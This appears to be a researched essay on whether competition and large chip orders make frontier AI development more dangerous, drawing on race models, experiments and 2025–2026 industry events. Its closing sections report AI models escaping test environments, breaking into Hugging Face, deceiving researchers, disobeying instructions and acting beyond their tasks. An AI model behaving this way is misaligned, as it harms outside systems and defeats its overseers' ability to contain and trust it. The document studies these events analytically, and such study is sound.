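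They also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects a net loss if it succeeds. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of bringing its developer a gain of 100 and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every company loses 200. Success is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. But a company that stays out while a rival builds the same AGI faces the same risk of disaster without the possible gain, which is worth −80. In UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026), Wioletta Dziuda says that companies in this position race "because other firms are racing".

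Gan's model also becomes more dangerous as labs join, although he assumes that every new lab brings its own compute:

| Labs | Cut in hazard required to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a single lab, the condition reduces to V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule.

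To isolate the effect of competition, Gan holds the total hazard constant at any given research share, however many labs there are. Each new lab therefore makes the other labs' models less dangerous by assumption. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the prize creates the strongest incentive when there are three labs, and adding more can make each lab slow down. Total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, which go up to five labs, because something can go wrong at more labs.

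Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which more teams make disaster less likely. In this case, each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and capability ranges from 0 to 5, so precautions slow a team down relatively little. Their formula then gives a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

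*Racing to Ruin* models two companies, but Fudenberg and Koh argue that its upper limit also applies to larger groups, as long as everyone sees immediately when someone stops. That condition seems harder to meet with ten companies than with two.

Which model fits chip orders better depends on supply. In a shortage, a newcomer takes chips from other companies, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Once factories expand, the newcomer's chips add to the total, which is closer to Gan's assumption. Both models predict that a newcomer increases the danger, but in the first, each company also has fewer resources, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find can itself raise or lower the risk.

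The models also differ on what happens when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too if they believe its commitment, but in Gan's main scenario, a small slowdown by one company does not change its rivals' speed.

### What the models leave out

Gan assumed that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, then set κ, the strength of the prize's pull, to the value that would make them do so. The model therefore shows only how strong that pull would have to be if labs raced this hard, and is not evidence that they do. The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because labs would then put more than half their compute into research even if speed had no effect on the prize.

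The labs in his model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose no income by diverting chips to research. Real developers would lose income, and Anthropic, for instance, would find it hard to meet its minimum payments to cloud companies without customers. This could make a lab slower to divert chips from customers to research, but better models also bring in more customers, so the overall effect is unclear.

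The common rule in Gan's model may also not be best for the public, because it maximizes the labs' combined profits and counts a catastrophe only as the end of those profits. A rule that also counted the lives lost would presumably be stricter, unless the public benefits of advanced AI were large enough to outweigh that loss.

The most serious gap in Gan's model for judging chip orders is that the labs never order chips. Their compute doubles every six months whatever they do, growing almost 3,000-fold over 69 months. In reality, a lab planning to use 0.06 percent of its compute for research would probably order far fewer chips, unless its customers needed them. Safety research in the model also doesn't speed up as total compute grows, so extra chips can make a lab faster but can't help it learn more about safety per month.

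One of Gan's checks gives a rough idea of what larger chip orders might do. He shortens the full-speed takeoff period from 18 to 12 months, as faster research would, and leaves the incentive to win unchanged. Racing labs then raise their research share to the maximum of 95 percent and finish in 9.4 months. With a 36-month takeoff period, they use only 33 percent. A shorter period concentrates the same risk in fewer months, so each extra month adds more risk and slowing down becomes less attractive. The check keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every case, so it doesn't measure how much risk the chips themselves would add.

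## When more chips could make a race safer

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let developers choose how much compute to buy, which Gan does not do. In their model, extra chips sometimes make a disaster less likely. Other arguments for large orders depend on what a developer could do with a long lead, or on how much compute is needed for safety research.

### Chip prices

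Each developer in the model buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B set how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β set how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute, and θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means 4-to-1 odds, or an 80 percent chance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every developer.

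Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds. The extra safety compute multiplies its safety by 2^α, but the extra performance divides it by 2^(θβ). The developer becomes safer only if α is greater than θβ. Jensen and colleagues find that the same comparison holds when identical developers compete. Dearer compute makes them safer if, and only if:

θ > α ÷ β

If α and β are both one half, doubling all of a developer's compute makes disaster less likely when θ is below 1 and more likely when θ is above 1. For a developer that starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the doubling raises that chance to 83 percent if θ is 0.5 and lowers it to 74 percent if θ is 2.

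Nobody knows θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That is mild evidence for a low θ, but the experiment dealt with harmful replies in conversation. As models become much more capable, keeping control of them may get harder much faster than preventing such replies does.

A large order can raise the price of chips for other buyers during a shortage, and lower it once suppliers have expanded to meet such orders. In late November 2026 the price was falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. According to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Anthropic was returning chips and SpaceX had cut its rental price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by almost 30 percent.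 If θ is high, cheaper chips make the race more dangerous.

A big customer may also get better terms than its rivals. In the model, a large enough discount for one developer makes a disaster almost impossible, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller discount can raise the risk, because the extra safety compute can't offset the developer's gain in performance. None of today's leading developers has an advantage close to the size needed for the safer result, which also assumes a fixed prize. Real developers profit from each gain in capability, so they would have some reason to hurry even without rivals.

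If only a modest discount is possible and safety gets much harder as capability grows, giving the discount to the more productive developer does less harm than giving it to the weaker one, which would bring the two closer together. Giving no discount is safer still. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

### What rivals learn from an order

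Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams can end up taking more risk when they know each other's capability. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, their model gives these chances of disaster:

| Range of possible capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 5 | 3% | 10% |

When teams' capabilities vary widely, making them public does more harm than good. If capabilities are secret, the danger comes from weak teams that gamble, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Publicity shifts the danger to contests between evenly matched teams, which are more common than contests between two weak ones.

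This assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, with a number m for how decisive a small advantage is. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of teams' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6. At that level, a team that skipped every precaution would beat an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8 percent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes a disaster less likely, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. If luck and good ideas still largely decide who leads in AI, public knowledge of capabilities should reduce the danger.

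A chip order does not show rivals how good the buyer's models are or how the buyer will divide its compute. Forss (2026), in *The AI infrastructure paradox*, calls announced demand a poor guide to lasting investment.

The missile race of the 1950s shows what can happen when rivals hear large numbers they cannot check. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the United States would give up, but the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the Americans built faster. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with a race. An inflated chip announcement, like Khrushchev's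 boast, can convince a competitor that it is behind without showing how far.

Rivals may also read an order as a sign that the buyer's research is going well. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies the same kind of inference from safety warnings. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic had built.

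In Ding's model, the rival weighs the downsides of speeding up, including the added danger, against a gain that is larger if the other lab has reached a milestone. If the downsides total 5 and the gain is 10 when the lab has reached the milestone and 2 when it has not, the rival speeds up once it thinks the chance of a milestone is above 37.5 percent. If the other lab's lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage the rival.

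Ding shows that if a lab gains nothing from issuing a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, it will warn only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. We cannot assume that a chip order brings more protection than danger, because it can alarm competitors just as a warning does but gives defenders nothing to fix. Competitors can also react quickly. Ding notes that OpenAI began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

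### Using a lead for safety

A developer far enough ahead can slow down and still win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this to a race in which companies compete indefinitely to stay in front. The larger the first company's lead over the second, the less reason the leader has to trade safety for speed. A chip order that widens the lead should therefore reduce risk, and the same order from the second-place company should increase it.

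*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes an equilibrium in which the leader uses its lead in this way. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the rival catches up. Suppose it stops at a point two months of full-speed development above the threshold, and the threshold rises half as fast as a company can develop. The threshold then catches up after four months. A leader that was six months ahead of its rival when it paused would then be safe and still have a two-month lead. If it had been only three months ahead, the rival would draw level while both were still in danger.

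Chips secure such a lead only if rivals don't get them as well. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its early progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan is writing about countries, but the same should apply to companies. If a leader's order prompts its rivals to order chips too, the leader may lose the time it hoped to gain.

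Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compares studying alignment in those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

Leaders have less often shown that they will slow down alone. Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. But METR, which began studying Anthropic that month, found that the company's progress had sped up. A company can work rapidly while releasing little. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company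 was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

A long lead can also make the follower reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A follower that considers losing the race almost as bad as a disaster has little reason to avoid the risk. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, however, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

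### Chips for safety research and defence

A developer can speed up its safety research by giving it more compute. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

A lab that raises the share of its compute used for safety from the usual 5 percent to 20 percent learns about safety 1.5 times as fast. If it stopped capability research and moved all of that compute to safety, the share would be 55 percent and it would learn about 2.2 times as fast as at 5 percent. A year at that speed would cut the hazard of every later model to 11 percent of what it would otherwise have been, while a year at the usual share would cut it to 36 percent.

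Growing compute also means that a lab that starts late needs a smaller share of its compute for research. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples each year, so a lab that waited a year could follow the full-speed path using one eighth of its compute for research instead of one half. It would reach every level of capability a year late and could use the rest of its compute for safety.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates what this could achieve. In one version, a lab puts all its compute into safety for the first year, then follows its original path while keeping every spare chip on safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. In a version with smaller losses for customers, the lab works only on safety for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers.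 The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent, and customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

This is the strongest argument for more chips as a safety measure, but it works only if the lab accepts the delay. A racing lab could use the same chips for capability research, and even a regulator would struggle to check how they were used, because safety research can be hard to tell apart from capability research.

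The benefit also depends on how productive safety research is. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because the lab would spend more months with each dangerous model. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute in the same scenario would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

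More chips could also help defenders against cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and used a programme called Project Glasswing to help defenders repair vulnerable software before attackers could exploit it. Searching more software takes more compute, and a developer short of chips would have to choose between serving defenders and serving paying customers. Defenders keep their advantage only while attackers lack a model of similar strength. If large chip orders bring such models to everyone sooner, defenders will have less time to make repairs, even though they have more compute.

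### The case for a cautious leader

Anthropic's founders argued that a careful company at the frontier could make the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and that its risk reports help the public and governments oversee the industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

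Amodei thinks this influence is stronger for the leading company, though a company further back has some too. By this argument, Anthropic needs enough chips to stay at or near the front. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Some evidence suggests that rivals copy safety practices. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Reece (2026) reports in *Pacing the frontier* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". But giving up a lead is a much bigger sacrifice than hosting evaluators, so rivals may not copy a developer that does so. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also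 sees a commercial side to the talk of slowing down, and suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

Gan's learning formula helps estimate how much influence a cautious leader would need. If the leader's example led every lab to double its safety share from 5 to 10 percent, which would be a remarkable achievement, safety knowledge would grow about 21 percent faster. That would offset only about three months of acceleration. If competition from the leader also shortened the takeoff period from 18 months to less than 15, the labs would finish with less safety knowledge than if the leader had never joined.

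Jensen and colleagues also doubt the value of helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals. They call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve. When only the winner can cause a disaster, giving this developer cheap chips is better than giving them to its rival if the two disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is. If they disagree only somewhat, helping the more cautious one often reduces safety.

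They get a similar result when the cautious developer expects to lose more from a disaster. Cheap chips for that developer push its less careful rival to cut corners, and the cautious one may be unable to offset the added risk. Cheap chips for the less careful developer can ease the pressure on it to cut corners, and the cautious one is less willing to cut its own safety in response. These developers care about safety only because they would lose money or the prize in a disaster. A developer that valued safety for its own sake might behave better, but its rivals would still react to its chips.

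So Amodei's argument works only if the cautious developer is much more careful than the company that would otherwise take its place, and if its example spreads faster than the competitive pressure it creates. Rivals' promises about evaluators are weak evidence for the second condition, but they don't show that any rival has slowed down.

### Stored-up chips and sudden jumps

An older argument for speed is that unused chips are dangerous. If developers stopped training larger models for several years while chips improved, they could train a far larger one as soon as they resumed, and capability might jump before anyone had time to adapt. This is called an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as how much the leading labs could quickly improve their systems, mainly by scaling up training, if they wanted to and were allowed to.

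For about a decade, some people who worried about AI argued for advancing as fast as possible, so that the smartest AI systems would always need most of the world's computing hardware. They reasoned that no single breakthrough could then suddenly produce thousands of very fast copies. But smoother progress is little help if it brings dangerous systems before anyone can control them, and *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* calls this approach suicidal because researchers are still too far from solving alignment.

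The argument has little historical support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. A reply on the AI Impacts blog objects that AI may be different. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause would stop, but progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

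The post *against argument from overhang risk* cites a chip shortage as evidence that a pause would not remove all or nearly all the obstacles to superhuman AI. A commenter disagrees, arguing that if each new generation of chips provided four times as much computing power per dollar, three generations during a pause would let the same investment buy 64 times as much. The post also notes that people use "overhang" for different claims. A pause that leads to faster progress afterwards may still be useful, though less so than its length suggests.

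In Gan's scenario, if a lab pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period, its compute quadruples and its research then runs twice as fast at any given capability. The lab then gets through the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end by only about five months.

Yet *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that this pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. This is because the lab uses a fairly safe model while it waits, and then spends less time using each of the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during the wait is more dangerous.

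That result assumes that training a stronger model is equally dangerous whether the lab gets there quickly or slowly. If sudden jumps are much more dangerous than gradual progress, catching up after a pause could add more risk than the pause removes. The AI Futures Project fears this could happen with international agreements, because chips that sit unused while an agreement lasts could produce a very fast takeoff once it ends.

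Even then, the argument supports using chips steadily, not ordering more of them. Every chip that developers order now adds to the overhang, the stock they could switch back to research after a pause. Existing contracts make an overhang hard to avoid. Some of Anthropic's minimum payments run until 2036, so a pause in 2028 would not by itself stop the chips from arriving. Anthropic would have to use them for customers or safety research, rent them out, or leave them idle until the pause ended.

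## What experiments and the industry's record show about safety under competition

The models in which racing lowers safety depend on assumptions about how developers respond to their rivals. Two studies published in 2026 examined such responses in a simple race game, played first by people and then by language models. The companies' conduct since 2025 is more realistic evidence, but it is harder to interpret because nobody can observe how they would have acted without competitors.

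### A race game with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them completed the experiment. They competed in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. They also earned points each round, and unsafe development paid more whatever the rival did:

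| Player's choice | Points if rival is safe | Points if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race:

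chance of a setback = maximum risk × unsafe rounds ÷ total rounds

The maximum risk was 10 percent for some pairs, 60 percent for others and 90 percent for the rest. The loser of the race faced no risk at all. For a game of nine rounds, the expected length, these rules give the following average points:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe (each earns) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
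| Both players always unsafe (each earns) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe (the unsafe player earns) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single unsafe choice is very tempting because it wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. But if both players choose the unsafe option in every round, they end up far worse off than two safe players, except when the maximum risk is 10 percent.

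After the first round, players chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time. The rate was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, were more reckless than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict unsafe choices.

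The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe move by the rival.

Falling behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead somewhat more likely to be unsafe again.

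Part of the difficulty is that unsafe choices put players ahead. A group of leaders will therefore contain many people who were reckless from the start, which can hide any calming effect of being ahead. An experiment could avoid this by giving randomly chosen players a head start. That would also match a chip order more closely, since the order gives one company an advantage unrelated to its attitude to safety.

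Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals' moves and race position only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm those effects.

### The same game played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human players. The models differed widely in how often they were unsafe during the first five rounds, and in what best predicted their choices:

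| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Maximum risk, for two of the three |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but it hardly reacted to what its rival had done. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This sharp switch is closer to the predictions of an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, than to human behavior. The model predicts unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent, and 2 percent at 90 percent.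 People's rate of unsafe choices fell only from 64 to 56 percent as the maximum risk rose.

People also varied more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. Human players used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two.

The models did not become steadily less safe as the number of competitors grew. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer, so these results do not refute the economic models in which more labs mean more danger.

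When the instructions described a model as the most risk-seeking type of company executive rather than the most cautious, its share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In the main comprehension test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the table do not include Qwen2.5-7B and may understand the game better. Even so, researchers cannot learn how executives would behave in a race just by having a language model play one.

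### How closely the game resembles the AI industry

Every player in the human experiment had a rival, so it did not test whether competition makes people less safe. Researchers would need a comparison group in which players develop the same technology alone or get no prize for finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that governments should reduce competitive pressure, which is reasonable but goes beyond what they measured.

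In the game, a setback also harms only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers and everyone else too. Real developers could therefore be more careful than the players, because coming second wouldn't protect them, or less careful, because they would bear only part of the damage. The game cannot show which effect is stronger.

Real companies also have far more at stake than £2, and more people who can stop a bad decision. Employees can object, customers can leave, and regulators can sue. But a company's managers may own shares that become much more valuable if it wins.

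In the game, people copied a rival's recklessness more readily than they responded to the danger itself. If companies behave the same way, we would expect their safety rules to depend on what their competitors do. Two leading developers have written such a condition into their policies.

### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

The time for safety testing at OpenAI appears to have shrunk sharply between 2023 and 2025. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had only days to check some new models for dangerous capabilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating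 it.

Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can check in hours what once took people weeks, but they mostly cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. A short automated test is likely to miss a problem that skilled testers need two months to discover.

Safety reports also came late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month. A late report prevents outsiders from checking a company's tests before the public starts using the model, though it does not prove that the company skipped them.

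Competition is a plausible cause in all these cases, though people close to the testing named it only in OpenAI's. Chip debts explain much less, because Google can pay for its chips from the profits of its other businesses, and OpenAI signed most of its largest infrastructure deals in the second half of 2025, after the reported cuts in testing time.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, a few days after the report on testing times, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version said that OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI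 also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause is a milder version of what players did in the race game. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards in response to a reckless rival, but not to the rival's level. The least careful developer therefore matters to everyone, because its safeguards set the level that OpenAI promises to stay above. If the clause worked as written, OpenAI would always be a little safer than the worst company in the industry, but it might still be very unsafe.

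One argument for such flexibility is that once a rival has released a model that helps people build weapons, withholding a similar model prevents little additional harm. This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer's control is a new danger even if the first has already escaped.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. That commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. According to TIME, the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that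 the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

This is the clearest example of competition weakening a safety commitment, because a senior executive gave competition as one reason. Anthropic also argued that tests of dangerous capabilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had done little to support industry-wide rules.

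Kaplan's explanation could mean that a company abandons a promise because keeping it would lose too much business, or because keeping it would make the world no safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the second argument, assuming that the rival will go ahead anyway. But Anthropic's competitors watch what it does, and if it announces in advance that it won't stop alone, they have less reason to stop.

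Anthropic made most of its enormous chip commitments after February 2026, so the timing does not suggest that chip debts forced the change. Dropping the promise may instead have made the later contracts easier to sign, because a contract that charges a company for chips whether or not it uses them is riskier if the company might have to halt training at any moment.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, the executives replied that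 the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

There were later warnings too. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments before the break-in, and that the company missed or failed to act on several of these signs.

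The models in the accident attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Testing a powerful model is itself dangerous if the company does not contain and watch it, so a company that rushes its tests can cause harm even if it completes them all. The usual picture of safety under competition, in which a company skips tests to launch sooner, leaves out this danger.

It is harder to say whether competition was to blame. The executives' reported reply mentions a release date but not a rival, and companies set release dates for many reasons, including promises to customers and investors. However, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports the view of Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of the security company Abundant Security. He thought OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more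 about beating rivals than protecting its infrastructure. Saxe is an outsider, so this is an informed opinion and not an account of how the executives decided.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, put more of the blame on OpenAI. He told the New York Times that its security was poor and that careless training had made its models inclined to do such things, though he thought other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Similar accidents at four competing companies are equally consistent with competition making everyone careless and with nobody yet knowing how to contain these models reliably. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety concern seriously but needs to improve faster.

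OpenAI had already signed huge infrastructure deals by the end of 2025, so chip debts could have contributed here, but they do not come up in the reported exchange.

In October 2026, three employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed accused it of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If the three are right, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to raise safety concerns, which would matter more when release schedules are tight. But the accusation doesn't by itself show that competition caused the dismissals.

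### When OpenAI slowed down

On 18 August 2026, a month after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments. Simple models of an all-out race would not predict such a pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold afterwards, although smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety.

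OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in and because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, which triggers stricter security requirements inside the company. So the framework, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival, also helped to slow it down.

OpenAI was under heavy commercial pressure when it paused frontier model training for two weeks, so competition does not always keep a developer from pausing. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, notes that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss meanwhile grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

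The pause may have set OpenAI back less than it appears. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Outsiders also cannot check how much work stopped. 刘 reports that some online commenters suspect the pause was marketing, or that companies could use safety as an excuse when a training run goes badly.

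A month later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports this from a Wall Street Journal story.

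OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) describes a broader halt that began on 20 September, after a model in a sealed test environment reached the internet. This halt covered tests of the top models as well as their training. The SnipVote page contains AI-written summaries of an article in The Verge, so its details are less reliable than its report of the pause itself. Anthropic made a narrower change in October, suspending live internet access for all its internal tests after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

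Cancelling a product weeks before its launch is better evidence of restraint than pausing work on a distant one, but self-interest could also explain it. Few businesses would want an assistant that lies to them and uses their apps without permission, so a developer competing for customers has its own reasons to fix such a model. Competition can improve safety when the harm would fall on customers. It gives much less protection against a model that serves its users well but makes it easier for a few of them to build a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers.

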